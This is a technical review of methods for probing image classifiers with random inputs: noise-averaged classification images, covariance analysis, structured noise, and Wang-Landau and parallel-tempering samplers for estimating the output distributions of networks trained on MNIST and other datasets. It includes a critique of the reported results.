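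$\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B = 2\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$

With enough noise images, the classification image is therefore a scaled copy of the weights. Ahumada proves a more general version, in which the threshold doesn't have to be zero and can vary randomly from trial to trial, as it does in people. The random variation makes the average fainter but doesn't change its pattern.

The same calculation shows how many images a researcher needs. With $N$ images split evenly, the sampling error in the difference between the two averages is about $2\sigma/\sqrt{N}$ at each pixel. If all $d$ weights are the same size, the true difference at each pixel is $2\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sqrt{d}$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about $0.8\sqrt{N/d}$. For MNIST-sized images, where $d = 784$, the ratio is about 0.9 with 1,000 images, which means the error is about as large as the pattern. It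 rises to 2.9 with 10,000 images and 29 with a million. A classifier that takes 224 by 224 colour photographs has 150,528 inputs, so it needs 192 times as many noise images for the same ratio. Rules that use few pixels are easier to recover. If only 50 of the 784 pixels mattered, 1,000 images would give those pixels a ratio of about 3.6.

When groups differ in size, the smaller group's average can show the classifier's pattern more clearly. Suppose a linear classifier assigns a label only to the 1% of noise images that match its pattern most strongly. The average of $z$ is about $2.7\sigma$ in that group, compared with $0.8\sigma$ for equal groups, and only about $-0.03\sigma$ in the other 99%. With a million images of 784 pixels, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 9.5 for the small group's average and about 1 for the large group's. Ahumada had noticed in his first experiments that averages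 from error trials looked clearer than those from correct trials, and his derivation explains that this happened because errors were rarer.

### Noise averages from networks trained on digits

In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) applied the method to a convolutional network trained on MNIST. The network has two layers of 5 by 5 filters, each followed by 2 by 2 pooling. These produce 50 maps of 4 by 4, which preserve roughly where in the image each pattern was, and later layers combine them. By contrast, the zero-or-one network of Liu and colleagues ignores position, except near the edges of the image, so its classification image would be close to an even grey, however well it classified the digits.

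Borji and Lin's network classifies 99.2% of test digits correctly. They ran it on a million noise images and averaged the images that received each label. It labelled most of them "8". They suggest this may be because an 8 shares much of its structure with other digits. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise as those digits. The network gave each of the ten averages the label of its group, except the average for 8, which it labelled "2". That average may have been mislabelled because the "8" group contains most of the noise images, so its average is close to the average of all of them. Weighting the images by the network's confidence, or keeping only the confident ones, made little difference to how the averages looked.

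The researchers then measured how much information the averages contain by using them as templates to classify test digits. They multiplied each test digit by each of the ten templates, pixel by pixel, summed the products and chose the digit with the largest total. They repeated the test with logistic regression, a linear classifier that has one set of weights per digit and applies softmax to the sums. Logistic regression classifies 92.46% of test digits correctly.

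| Template for each digit | Test digits classified correctly | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Noise averages from the convolutional network | 25.8% | Legible for 0 to 7 |
| Noise averages from logistic regression | 47.6% | Do not resemble digits |
| Average training image of the digit | 63.1% | Blurred digits |
| Weights of the logistic regression | 83.8% | The classifier's own weights |

All four sets of templates did better than guessing, which would give about 10% accuracy, but the illegible noise averages did almost twice as well as the legible ones. One reason is that logistic regression is linear, so its noise averages reflect the weights it applies to every image. The network is nonlinear, so its averages give at best a linear approximation of how it responds to noise.

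Another reason is that an image can look like a digit without being good at separating that digit from others. An average 3 and an average 8 are bright in many of the same places, so ink there adds to both totals. The pixels that distinguish them are on the left, where only the 8 has ink. Good weights emphasise such differences and are negative where ink counts against a digit, so they can look like blotches. The average training images are recognisable as digits but classify worse than the weights.

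Borji and Lin suggest that the legible averages may mean that convolutional networks extract features the way human vision does. The templates' accuracy is a reason to doubt this, because they lack most of what the network uses to get 99.2% of digits right. But the comparison may be somewhat unfair to noise averages, because rarely assigned labels produce averages with higher contrast, and adding up products favours high-contrast templates. A more direct test would check how often the templates reproduce the network's labels on new noise. This would follow the aim that *Learning visual biases from human imagination* (2014) sets for classification images, which is to estimate a rule that makes the same mistakes as the observer.

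Borji and Lin repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The averages did not look like any of these objects. They suggest this is because the objects are less well aligned in the photographs than the centred digits are in MNIST. Used as templates, the averages still classified 23.71% of the test photographs correctly, not far below the 28.69% for averages of training images.

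Neuroscientists use the same technique on single neurons. They show an animal random images and average the images that came just before the neuron fired, counting an image twice if it produced two electrical pulses, or spikes. This is the spike-triggered average:

$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$

where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ the number of spikes it produced and $n$ the total number of spikes. Borji and Lin replaced spikes with the activity of units inside their networks. For the first layer, the averages matched the filters that the networks had learned. The linear derivation predicts this, since a first-layer filter only multiplies and adds before its output passes through one simple function. The match confirms that the procedure works where theory says it should, but it says little about deeper units.

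### Rules that averaging cannot find

Averaging fails completely for some simple rules, such as those that give opposite patterns the same label. For example, a classifier might label an image "edge" whenever its left half differs strongly from its right half, whichever side is brighter. The label then depends on $|w \cdot x|$, the size of the weighted sum without its sign. Swapping light and dark in a noise image turns $x$ into $-x$, which is just as likely to occur and gets the same label, so the two cancel in the average. Both groups therefore average to flat grey, no matter how many images the researcher uses, and no pixel appears to matter in the classification image, even though the label depends on them.

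The pattern survives in the way pixels vary together. Suppose the classifier answers "edge" for half of all noise images. Within that half, the variance along the direction $w$ is about $1.86\sigma^2$, because only images with large positive or negative sums qualify. In the other half it is about $0.14\sigma^2$. In every direction at right angles to $w$, it is $\sigma^2$ in both halves. The covariance matrix, which records how each pair of pixels varies together, is then

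$\Sigma = \sigma^2 I + (v - \sigma^2)\,\frac{w w^T}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$

where $v$ is the variance along $w$ in that group and $I$ is the matrix for independent pixels of variance 1. A standard calculation splits such a matrix into directions (eigenvectors) and the variance along each (eigenvalues). The one direction with an unusual variance is $w$, although the calculation cannot tell $w$ from $-w$. For neurons, this is called spike-triggered covariance, and the formula is

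$\Lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i (x_i - \mu)(x_i - \mu)^T$

For a classifier, $y_i$ is 1 if image $i$ gets the label and 0 otherwise.

Even unsorted noise varies more in some directions than in others by chance. In 500,000 images of 784 pixels, the largest variance in any direction is about $1.08\sigma^2$, far below 1.86, but in 5,000 images it is about $1.95\sigma^2$. A fair test therefore compares the images in a class with an equal number of noise images picked at random.

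Measuring the variance of each pixel separately can miss a pattern spread over many pixels. *Noise, multisensory integration, and previous response in perceptual disambiguation* takes this approach with people who see an ambiguous display as either "bouncing" or "streaming". It compares both the average noise and its squared deviation at each point, which can reveal that an observer responds to contrast of either sign at a particular place. In the edge example, however, nearly all the information is in the relations between pixels. The pattern is spread over 784 pixels, so the variance of any one pixel differs between the groups by only about 0.2%, which is less than the sampling error even with a million images.

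Comparing covariances also misses some rules. If the label depends on whether the product of three separate weighted sums is positive, the two groups have the same averages and the same covariances. Borji and Lin computed only averages and left covariance for later work, so their pictures could not show even the simpler rules that covariance can detect.

Cancellation is often partial, which makes it harder to notice. If a classifier accepts a stroke in any of several positions, the average shows one faint smear, as if the classifier preferred a wide, soft stroke. Something similar seems to happen in people. In *Nonlinear features in vernier acuity*, Barth, Beard and Ahumada returned to the task of judging whether two lines are level. They rejected the best linear template as an explanation of the observers' answers, even when they fitted one to each observer separately. The first non-linear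 element they considered was uncertainty about position.

Ahumada's work also suggests a check for non-linearity. If an observer is linear, the noise averages have the same pattern whichever image lies under the noise, apart from their sign and contrast. Listeners in his hearing experiments failed this check, because they weighted frequencies differently depending on whether the tone was present. Borji and Lin found more consistent patterns in networks trained to separate two digits, such as 1 and 7. They used about 10 million images that mixed a digit with noise. The template from pure noise was fainter than the one from images with 30% digit and 70% noise, but the two looked similar, which is evidence that these simple networks use some of the same pixels in both settings.

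### Noise with built-in structure

Most pixel noise looks nothing like a digit or a face, so researchers often use noise with some structure to get clear averages from fewer images. Borji and Lin described every MNIST training digit as a sum of 960 small striped patches (Gabor wavelets), found the 250 combinations that accounted for 96.1% of the variation, and mixed these at random. With a million such images, the averages looked more like digits, and their accuracy as templates rose from 25.8% to 35.5%. For CIFAR-10, the same approach lowered accuracy from 23.71% to 21.67%. They also drew images from two barely trained digit generators, and about 100 of these images were enough for recognisable averages.

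This gain comes with a distortion in the averages. When noise has a covariance matrix $C$ rather than varying equally in every direction, the difference between the averages of a linear classifier's two groups points along $Cw$ instead of $w$. If the noise's standard deviation is three times as large in one direction as in another, and the classifier weights both equally, the first appears nine times as strongly in the difference. Noise made from digits varies most in digit-like directions, so its averages would look more like digits even if the classifier gave those directions no special weight. The digit-like noise could also make the averages classify better, since average digits are fairly good templates. A researcher can correct the distortion by multiplying the difference by the inverse of $C$, which amounts to fitting a linear regression of the label on the noise. The correction works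 only for directions in which the noise varies.

Structured noise has become common since 2020. Song, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*, compared how networks and people judge whether a face is male or female. They started with a face midway between the average male and female faces, and added noise made of 4,092 wave patterns of different widths and orientations. Sixteen people each judged 1,000 of these faces. VGG-Face, a network trained to identify individuals, judged 20,000 after further training on the new task. The classification images from the people and the network had a correlation of 0.73, with the closest agreement for the broadest patterns (0.87) and the weakest for the finest (0.11).

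The researchers also tested AlexNet, which was originally trained on photographs of objects. After the same further training, it classified 89.3% of test faces correctly, compared with 98.6% for VGG-Face. But its classification image had a correlation of only −0.04 with the people's, and the researchers concluded that it relied on completely different information.

Another of their tests casts doubt on that reading. They used each classification image as a template to score 26,902 real faces, then measured the gap between the average female and male scores in standard deviations. The gap was 1.62 for VGG-Face's template, 1.58 for the people's and 0.30 for a template with its pixels shuffled. AlexNet's template gave −0.35, so it separated the faces hardly better than the shuffled one did, and in the wrong direction. AlexNet is right about nine faces in ten, so it must use something that separates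 them. The study shows only that this method didn't find it, perhaps because AlexNet's response to the noise was far from linear, or because it treats noise on a single face differently from the differences between real faces. The success of VGG-Face's template on real faces is good evidence that it describes something that network uses.

*Deep networks may capture biological behavior for shallow, but not deep, empirical characterizations* gives a related warning about comparing networks with people. It tested deep networks and human observers on the same task, detecting simple bars at different contrasts, and analysed both in the same way. The networks resembled people on coarse measures of behaviour but not on detailed ones.

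Researchers can also randomly vary features other than pixels. *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior* varies the settings of a three-dimensional face generator. On each of 1,800 trials, a model picked from six random faces the one it rated most similar to a familiar person. Relating each setting to the ratings gave a description of the face's shape instead of a blurred picture. *Sleep deprivation detected by voice analysis* probed classifiers of voice recordings with 9,800 to 20,000 random inputs each, built from the main ways in which the recordings varied. *Time^2* (2026), a study of human vision, notes that researchers can randomly sample any set of features, including those inside a deep network. Using such features makes the average easier to read but limits it to what those features can express.

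### Labels that noise rarely or never gets

A classifier may assign almost no noise images to some classes. Borji and Lin's Fashion-MNIST network labelled 484,047 of a million structured noise images as bags, 203 as sneakers and 3 as sandals. Three images are far too few to average into a useful template. Two other kinds of network that they trained on MNIST, one without filters and one that reads the image in sequence, labelled no noise images as "1".

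The problem was much worse on ImageNet. The researchers ran seven existing networks on a million noise images built from CIFAR-10's patterns, then used the averages as templates for 50,000 test photographs. To save computing time, they used images of 32 by 32 pixels, although the networks had been trained on images of 224 by 224.

| Network | Photographs classified correctly | Classes without a noise image (of 1,000) |
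|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 0.180% | 564 |
| ResNet101 | 0.152% | 539 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.118% | 998 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.104% | 999 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.102% | 999 |
| MNASNet | 0.082% | 922 |
| VGG-19 | 0.074% | 994 |

Guessing would label about 50 photographs correctly (0.1%), give or take about 7 by chance. ResNet152's templates labeled 90 correctly and ResNet101's 76, both clearly more than chance. The other five networks' templates did not clearly beat guessing. SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet gave all million images the same label, so each had only one group and no others to compare it with.

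Borji and Lin expect more samples to help, but a class that receives no noise images gives little indication of how many more are needed. If none of a million independent noise images gets a label, the label's true share of the noise is probably below about three in a million. If all 256 values of a pixel are equally likely, the label could still apply to so many 28 by 28 images that their count would have 1,883 digits.

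## Sampling all possible images at each output value

Collecting more noise images is a slow way to find images with rare labels. Liu and colleagues built a sampler that steers toward rare logits and aims to spend equal time at every logit a network can produce. It also estimates how many images receive each logit and provides example images from every logit bin it reaches.

### Counting the images at each score

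The output distribution gives the number of images at each score:

$\rho(z) = \sum_x \delta(z - y(x))$

The sum runs over every image $x$ in the input space, $y(x)$ is the network's logit for that image, and $\delta$ equals 1 when its argument is zero and 0 otherwise. Logits can take any value, so in practice the researchers count images in bins one unit wide. The counts are too large for a computer to store directly, so they work with the natural logarithm:

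$S(z) = \ln \rho(z)$

If $S$ is 10 higher in one bin than in another, the first bin holds $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as many images. There are $256^{784} = e^{4347}$ possible 28 by 28 greyscale images, so $S$ cannot exceed 4,347 in any bin.

Physicists already had methods for this kind of count. In a simple model of a magnet, each atom points up or down, and every arrangement has an energy. The number of arrangements at each energy is the density of states, and its logarithm is the entropy. Liu and colleagues treat an image as an arrangement and its logit as the energy, so the output distribution is a density of states. They point out that energy functions in physics are fairly simple and symmetric, while neural networks are not.

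For a very simple classifier, the count needs no sampler. Take 28 by 28 images in which every pixel is black (0) or white (1). The classifier adds 1 for each white pixel in one set of 392 pixels and subtracts 1 for each white pixel in the other 392. The first set might form a thick ring. The template is the image with exactly that set in white. If $k$ pixels of an image match the template, its score is $k - 392$, so the number of images with score $z$ is

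$\rho(z) = \binom{784}{392 + z}$

Scores run from −392 to 392. Random images have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 14, and a million of them would probably include none above 70. Only the template, one of about $10^{236}$ possible images, scores 392, so random sampling would effectively never find it.

### The Wang-Landau algorithm

Like Bayes-TrEx, the sampler of Liu and colleagues moves between images by accepting or rejecting small changes, but it weights the images differently. To spend equal time at every score, it has to give each image the weight $1/\rho(z)$, where $z$ is the image's score. Each bin then has a total weight of 1, whether it contains a million images or one. All images in a bin have the same weight, so the sampler finds representative inputs there, with no preference for clear or varied pictures.

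These weights depend on $\rho$, the quantity the researcher wants to find. *An efficient, multiple range random walk algorithm* (Wang and Landau, 2001) samples without knowing $\rho$ in advance by correcting an estimate of it at every step. The algorithm keeps two histograms. One, $\tilde S$, holds the current estimate of the logarithm of each bin's count, and the other, $H$, records the number of visits to each bin in the current round. Both start at zero, and the size of the update, $\ln f$, starts at 1. For images, the steps are as follows.

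1. Change a random pixel of the current image $x$, which has score $z$, to get a new image $x'$ with score $z'$.
2. Accept the new image with probability $\min(1, e^{\tilde S(z) - \tilde S(z')})$. Otherwise keep the old one.
3. Find the bin of whichever image the sampler now holds. Add $\ln f$ to $\tilde S$ and 1 to $H$ in that bin.
4. Repeat until $H$ is roughly flat. Wang and Landau required every bin to have at least 80% of the average number of visits.
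5. Set $H$ back to zero, halve $\ln f$, keep $\tilde S$ and start another round. Stop when $\ln f$ falls below $10^{-8}$, which takes 27 halvings.

Step 3 pushes the sampler away from scores it has already visited often. The longer it stays in a bin, the higher $\tilde S$ becomes there, so the sampler becomes more likely to accept moves out of that bin and less likely to accept moves back into it. If $\tilde S$ is 12 in one bin and 10 in its neighbour, the sampler always accepts a proposed move into the neighbour but accepts only about 14% of proposed moves back. Large updates in the early rounds push the sampler across the whole range quickly, and smaller updates later refine the estimate.

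The template classifier shows why the sampler spends equal time in each bin. Once $\tilde S$ is correct, any change to the template lowers its score to 391, and the sampler accepts that change with probability 1/784 because 784 images have that score. From one of those images, only one change in 784 restores the template, but the sampler always accepts it. Leaving the template and returning to it from the next score down are therefore equally likely, so the sampler spends as much time on the template as on all 784 of those images combined. Over the full range of 785 scores, it spends one step in 785 on the template, which random noise would produce once in $10^{236}$ attempts.

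The result gives only relative counts, because adding the same constant to $\tilde S$ in every bin changes none of the acceptance probabilities. One known count is enough to determine the constant. *Density of states in neural networks* (2024), which uses the algorithm to count settings of a network's weights, sets the constant so that the counts add up to the total number of settings. For images, the total number of possible images can be used in the same way.

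Wang and Landau tested their method on a 32 by 32 grid of model atoms, for which the exact counts are known, and their estimate of the logarithm of the counts had an average error of 0.035%. But Belardinelli and Pereyra found in *Fast algorithm to calculate density of states* that the error eventually stops falling, no matter how long the program runs. The halving in step 5 causes this. If the rounds are about equally long, each one corrects the estimate half as much as the one before, so the total of all later corrections has a fixed limit and may be too small to undo early mistakes.

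To fix this, they stop halving $\ln f$ once it has fallen to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of attempted moves per bin, and set it to $1/t$ from then on. The later corrections can then add up to any size. In their tests, the error kept falling in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, so running the program four times as long halved the error. Liu and colleagues used the original halving.

### Choosing pixels by their effect on the score

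Random changes become inefficient at rare scores. In the template example, an image with a score of 372 has 764 matching pixels and 20 that don't match, so only 2.6% of random changes raise its score. The sampler has to reject about 97% of the rest, or it would quickly fall back to common scores, so about 95% of its steps leave the image unchanged.

*Oops I Took A Gradient* (Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues, 2021) describes the same waste in models of MNIST digits. Most pixels are in the background or inside a stroke and will almost certainly stay as they are, while those at the edge of a stroke are likely to change. Testing every pixel to find the worthwhile changes would take 784 runs of the network per step. The paper's method, Gibbs-With-Gradients, estimates the effects of all 784 changes from a single gradient, which lists how the output responds to a small change in each pixel.

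Let $f(x)$ be the logarithm of an image's weight. For black and white pixels, the estimated effect of flipping pixel $i$ is

$d_i = -(2x_i - 1)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$

The factor in front is +1 for a black pixel, which can only become brighter, and −1 for a white one. The sampler picks pixel $i$ with a probability proportional to $e^{d_i/2}$. Dividing by 2 is a compromise. If the sampler favoured the best changes more strongly, it would propose moves whose reverse it would hardly ever propose, and the acceptance rule would reject many of them. If it favoured them less, it would waste more proposals.

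Liu and colleagues put this proposal into the Wang-Landau algorithm by setting $f(x) = -\tilde S(y(x))$. (Their text leaves out the minus sign, but their algorithm includes it.) The slope for each pixel is then a product:

$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = -\tilde S'(z)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}$

The first factor gives the direction in which scores become rarer, and the second gives the effect of each pixel on the logit. Together they lead the sampler to change pixels that move the logit toward rarer scores. A histogram has steps instead of slopes, so the researchers draw a smooth line through its values. When pixels have 256 brightness levels, the sampler chooses a pixel and its new value from 784 × 255 = 199,920 possible changes.

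The acceptance rule needs a correction because the sampler no longer picks pixels evenly:

$A = \min\left(1,\; e^{\tilde S(z) - \tilde S(z')}\,\frac{q(x|x')}{q(x'|x)}\right)$

Here $q(x'|x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ from $x$. Without the second fraction, the sampler would collect too many of the images that it is more likely to propose.

For the image that scores 372, each of the 20 useful changes is now about 38 times as likely to be proposed as each of the 764 others. Half of all proposals therefore raise the score, up from 2.6%. The sampler accepts nearly all proposals instead of about one in 20.

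This example makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the slopes of a linear classifier predict the effect of every change exactly, while those of a neural network predict it only approximately. Grathwohl and colleagues prove that the approximation reduces efficiency by at most a constant factor, which depends on how fast the slopes change from one image to the next. In one model of a magnet, the sampler keeps at least 67% of its efficiency per step, whatever the number of atoms. Their proof applies to fixed weights, but the combined algorithm changes the weights at every step.

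### Accuracy and speed

The best check of the sampler uses 5 by 5 black and white images, because the researchers knew the true counts for them. The network they examined classified 99.7% of test images correctly. After they scaled the histograms to the same maximum, the sampled output distribution almost exactly matched the true one. The test is fair but easy, because $S$ cannot exceed 17.3 in so small a space. On full-size digits, the sampler has to measure differences in the thousands.

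The researchers compared the gradient version with random changes on full-size zeros and ones, using the small convolutional network, which had a test accuracy of 97.8%. Within two rounds, the gradient version covered logits from about −55 to 18. The random version covered only −55 to −53 in 60 million steps, which took about ten days and amounted to more than 76,000 attempted changes per pixel. The researchers had first confirmed that their random version worked on a 16 by 16 magnet, so a simple programming error is unlikely to explain the result.

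The comparison is loose because one method is measured in rounds and the other in steps. A gradient step also takes longer. In the implementation by Grathwohl and colleagues, it took about 2.1 times as long as the simplest one-pixel update. Still, the random version made so little progress that it would have been useless for this network at any plausible speed per step.

The sampler can reach a logit and still give a wrong count of the images there. The estimated distribution, taken from the fifth round, peaks near −55 and falls steadily toward positive logits. Liu and colleagues report that images are rarer than at the peak by a factor of $e^{2000}$ at a logit of −20 and $e^{5500}$ at a logit of 18. The second figure is impossible because the whole space contains only $e^{4347}$ images, so the counts in two non-empty bins cannot differ by more than that factor. The estimate of $S$ at the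 top of the range is therefore wrong by at least 1,150.

Perhaps the updates were still too large, since Wang and Landau's stopping rule calls for halving them 27 times. The combination of the two methods might also be biased. The researchers say each method is known to converge, but they have no proof that the combination does. The failure of the random version suggests that high logits may still be extremely rare in this network, but the exact factors are not reliable.

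The flatness check was also looser than Wang and Landau's. Liu and colleagues used 400 bins, for logits from −300 to 100, and accepted a histogram as flat if the difference between its highest and lowest counts was smaller than the average count. With an average of 100 visits per bin, counts ranging from 40 to 130 would pass, while Wang and Landau would have required at least 80 in every bin.

The check must have covered only bins that the sampler had already reached. An unvisited bin has a count of zero, so including one would make the gap between the highest and lowest counts at least as large as the average count, and the histogram would fail. A histogram can therefore pass even if the sampler hasn't reached part of the range, and an empty bin may mean that no image has that logit or that the sampler hasn't found one.

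This problem came up with ResNet-18, a deeper network that classified every test image correctly. In the first round, the sampler found logits from about −220 to −33, and the counts fell sharply at the upper end. Test digits have higher logits than that, so the researchers ran the sampler separately between −30 and 20. Splitting the range is a standard technique. Wang and Landau used 15 separate walks for their largest magnet, but their ranges overlapped, so they could match the counts where two ranges met. ResNet-18's two ranges have a gap between them, so the counts in one can't be compared with those in the other. The sampler was still converging when the researchers reported the results, and they drew no conclusions about this network's distribution.

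Consecutive images differ by at most one pixel, so they are not independent examples even when the histogram is correct. Liu and colleagues therefore kept one image per 50,000 pixel changes, or about 64 changes per pixel, and collected 200 images for each five-unit range of logits.

The method also handles one output at a time, which is enough for telling zeros from ones. For ten digits, a joint histogram with 73 bins per logit would need about $4 \times 10^{18}$ bins, so anyone using the method has to choose one or two scores to follow. The researchers leave larger images, such as those in ImageNet, for future samplers to handle.

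### Newer samplers

Liu and colleagues have since changed both parts of their method. In the first version of their study of precision over the input space, which measures how often people agree with a model's output, they replaced one-pixel changes with a proposal that alters many pixels at once. They also stopped using the slope of $\tilde S$ to set the strength of the push. Instead, the sampler draws that strength at random and moves toward higher logits until it reaches the highest known logit, then turns back. If a bin still needs more visits, the sampler stays there and makes small changes.

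They describe these rules as heuristic fixes, and the rules make the sampler differ further from the two methods with proofs. They applied this approach to a network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs with 88% accuracy. The output distribution had not converged, but the images showed the same patterns as those from a separate sampler. This match is stronger evidence for the patterns than for the counts, since two samplers can find the same kinds of image and still give different estimates of how many there are.

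The later version of the study, which deals with language models, uses parallel tempering. This method runs several samplers, or chains, side by side. Each gives an image or text the weight $e^{\beta z}$, where $z$ is the score and $\beta$ differs from chain to chain. A chain with $\beta = 0$ wanders through ordinary noise, and chains with larger values seek higher scores. From time to time, two chains $i$ and $j$ propose to exchange their current inputs, and they do so with probability

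$\min\left(1,\; e^{(\beta_i - \beta_j)(z_j - z_i)}\right)$

*A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) explains that chains with flatter weights explore more freely and that the exchanges let the other chains benefit.

The output distribution then follows from the visits. If $h_\beta(z)$ is the share of a chain's visits at score $z$, then

$S(z) = \ln h_\beta(z) - \beta z + c_\beta$

where $c_\beta$ is an unknown constant for each chain. Neighbouring chains visit some of the same scores, and matching their estimates there links the constants. In the template example, a chain with $\beta = 0.288$ visits scores around 56, because at that score 448 pixels match and 336 don't, a ratio of $4/3 = e^{0.288}$.

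The researchers checked this version on a small language model that reads sequences of eight digits. There are only 100 million of these sequences, so they could run the model on all of them. The sampled counts came very close to the true ones. This test space is about as small as the space of 5 by 5 images.

*Progressive Tempering Sampler with Diffusion* (2025) calls parallel tempering the state of the art among methods of this family, and *Enhancing Gradient-based Discrete Sampling via Parallel Tempering* (2025) combines it with gradient-based changes to discrete inputs such as pixels. However, *From Continuous Dynamics to Practical Gradient-Based Samplers* (2026) warns that the method's performance depends strongly on the $\beta$ values and on the frequency of attempted swaps between chains.

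Parallel tempering also has a weakness that the Wang-Landau algorithm was designed to avoid. If $S$ curves upward over some range of scores, every chain, whatever its $\beta$, mostly visits scores on either side of that range and few in between. Wang and Landau found this problem in a magnet with two stable phases. At the temperature where the phases are equally common, states between them were about a billion times rarer than states at either phase's peak. Ordinary sampling could not cross that gap, but their algorithm could. A cliff like the one in ResNet-18 might cause similar trouble, so it would be sensible to compare both methods on such a network.

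Several recent studies use the Wang-Landau algorithm to sample parts of a network instead of its inputs. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) uses a two-dimensional histogram to count settings of a network's weights by their accuracy on training and test data. With images, such a histogram could track two scores at once, such as the logits of two easily confused digits. *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (2026) samples groups of units inside a network using the $1/t$ schedule, which could also be applied to images.

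*Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla et al.) avoids sampling by calculating guaranteed limits on the share of random inputs that score below any given value. The method covers convolutional networks, and the limits approach the true share as the calculation becomes finer. Samplers lack such a guarantee, but the limits would have to be extraordinarily tight to be useful for rare scores, since a share of $e^{-2000}$ is less than one in $10^{868}$. The calculation also produces no images for a person to look at.

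### Why representative images look like noise

Liu and colleagues found no recognisable digits among their sampled images, even at logits that real digits receive. This doesn't show that the network's rule has nothing to do with digits, because the template classifier's representative inputs still look like noise even though its rule is as sensible as a linear rule can be.

Images with a score of 56, four standard deviations above the average for random images, match the template in 448 of their 784 pixels. All arrangements of those matches are equally common, so a pixel with a positive weight is white with probability 448/784, or 0.57, and a pixel with a negative weight is white with probability 0.43. Both probabilities are so close to the 0.5 of plain noise that a single image would look like static to a person.

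| Score | Pixels that match the template | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.8% |
| 56 | 57% | About 1 in 106,000 |
| 196 | 75% | About 1 in $10^{46}$ |
| 392 | 100% | 1 in $10^{236}$ |

Some images with a score of 56 are legible. One could reproduce an 8 by 14 pixel piece of the template perfectly and fill the rest with noise in which half the pixels match. But of the roughly $10^{231}$ images with this score, only about one in $10^{30}$ has that particular piece intact. Noise images can reach the same score with matches spread over the whole image, and there are vastly more of these. A sampler that samples uniformly from the bin will therefore return noise every time.

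The pattern is still there, and averaging makes it visible. Suppose a researcher averages independent images with a score of 56, then marks each pixel white if the average is above mid-grey and black if it is below. The result matches 57% of the template's pixels with one image, about 67% with ten, and about 98% with 200. A researcher who looked at ten images one by one would not see the ring, but the average of 200, the number that Liu and colleagues collected for each group, would show it clearly. A classification image works on the same principle, but each image here contains five times as much of the pattern as the average noise image with a positive score.

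However, averaging may not help with the network that Liu and colleagues studied, because its output depends little on position. A blank average would therefore not prove that the network's rule was senseless either.

Images from the top of the range are more informative. In the template example, three-quarters of the pixels match at a score of 196, enough to make a thick ring visible through the noise, and at 392 the image is identical to the template. If a sampler really reached a classifier's highest score and the images there still looked like static, the classifier could not be matching images to a clean template. It could still be counting small strokes wherever they occur, a crude rule that still makes some sense for telling zeros from ones. Unrecognisable samples show that a network gives digit-like scores to images that aren't digits, but on their own they don't show that it ignores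 the features of real digits.

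## What the sampled images showed about small networks

Liu and colleagues looked through the images their sampler had collected at each logit to see what changed as the logit rose. They did this for three networks that tell zeros from ones: one for 5 by 5 images, the small convolutional network for full-size digits, and ResNet-18. They stress that their observations apply only to the networks they trained.

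### What changed as the logit rose

For the 5 by 5 network, the image counts formed a single wide peak centred on a logit of −5, so the network labels most black and white patterns "0". The researchers had expected most images to get a logit near 0, with a small bump on either side for images that resemble a digit. They show three images with logits between 0 and 20, all with white centre pixels, and two with logits between −20 and −30, both with black ones. They concluded that the network has probably learned to associate a white centre with a 1 and a black centre with a 0.

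This reading is plausible, because a shrunken 1 has its stroke in the middle and a shrunken 0 has its hole there. But five images are weak evidence for it. Even if every pixel were random, at least one of the 25 would separate the two groups this cleanly about 80% of the time. The researchers had already run the network on every possible image, so they could have checked the reading directly by measuring the share of images with a white centre at each logit.

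For the full-size convolutional network, the researchers printed ten randomly chosen images from the 200 in each group of five logits. They recognised no digits, but noticed that more of the images had a black background as the logit rose. They suggested that the network may rely heavily on the background. ResNet-18's images showed similar patterns at logits between −30 and 20, but had wider noisy borders. The researchers saw no obvious pattern between −220 and −33.

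The convolutional network gives most noise images a logit of about −55 and real test digits logits between −20 and 12, a result that doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the pictures. A logit of −55 corresponds to a probability of about $10^{-24}$ for "1", so the network classifies this noise as a 0 with higher confidence than any real 0 in the test set. A safety check that flagged only uncertain inputs would therefore let the noise through.

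The black backgrounds need more careful interpretation, but they are unlikely to be a coincidence. Nearly all the images in a bin are as random as their score permits. In plain noise, a pixel has a 1 in 10 chance of being in the darkest tenth of the brightness range, so the chance that 392 chosen pixels are all that dark is 1 in $10^{392}$. If representative images at high logits are mostly black, either the network requires it or the sampler introduced it.

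The sampler starts each round from a real test digit, which has a black background, but this probably doesn't explain the result, because the sampler went down to −55 and back up again, and the researchers kept only widely spaced images. A run that started from noise would rule this explanation out.

A related study shows why the spacing matters. Liu and colleagues also sampled sentences that a language model classifies as positive. All five of the long examples they print have "dazzling" followed by "textual" near the beginning. "Dazzling" is a likely cue for positive sentiment, but "textual" probably appears only because the sampler carried it over from one example to the next.

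### Why the backgrounds might turn black

Zeros and ones in MNIST both have black backgrounds, so the background alone cannot separate them. To explain the pattern, Liu and colleagues conjecture that noise images are closer to zeros than to ones. They tested this by measuring the average distance between noise and real digits, which was 0.3121 for zeros and 0.3236 for ones. The distance between zeros and ones was 0.1652. They say that a firm conclusion would need more rigorous experiments.

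The check supports the conjecture less than it appears to. The values fit a simple measure, the average squared difference between matching pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. For a noise pixel $u$ that is equally likely to have any brightness, and a digit pixel $x$, the average is

$\mathbb{E}\,(u - x)^2 = \frac{1}{3} - x(1 - x)$

If $x$ is pure black or pure white, this equals 1/3. All images made only of black and white pixels are therefore equally far from noise, whether they show a 0, a 1 or nothing. Only grey pixels reduce the distance, and in MNIST they lie mostly along the edges of strokes. If the researchers used this measure, zeros came out closer to noise because they have a longer outline and so about twice as much grey.

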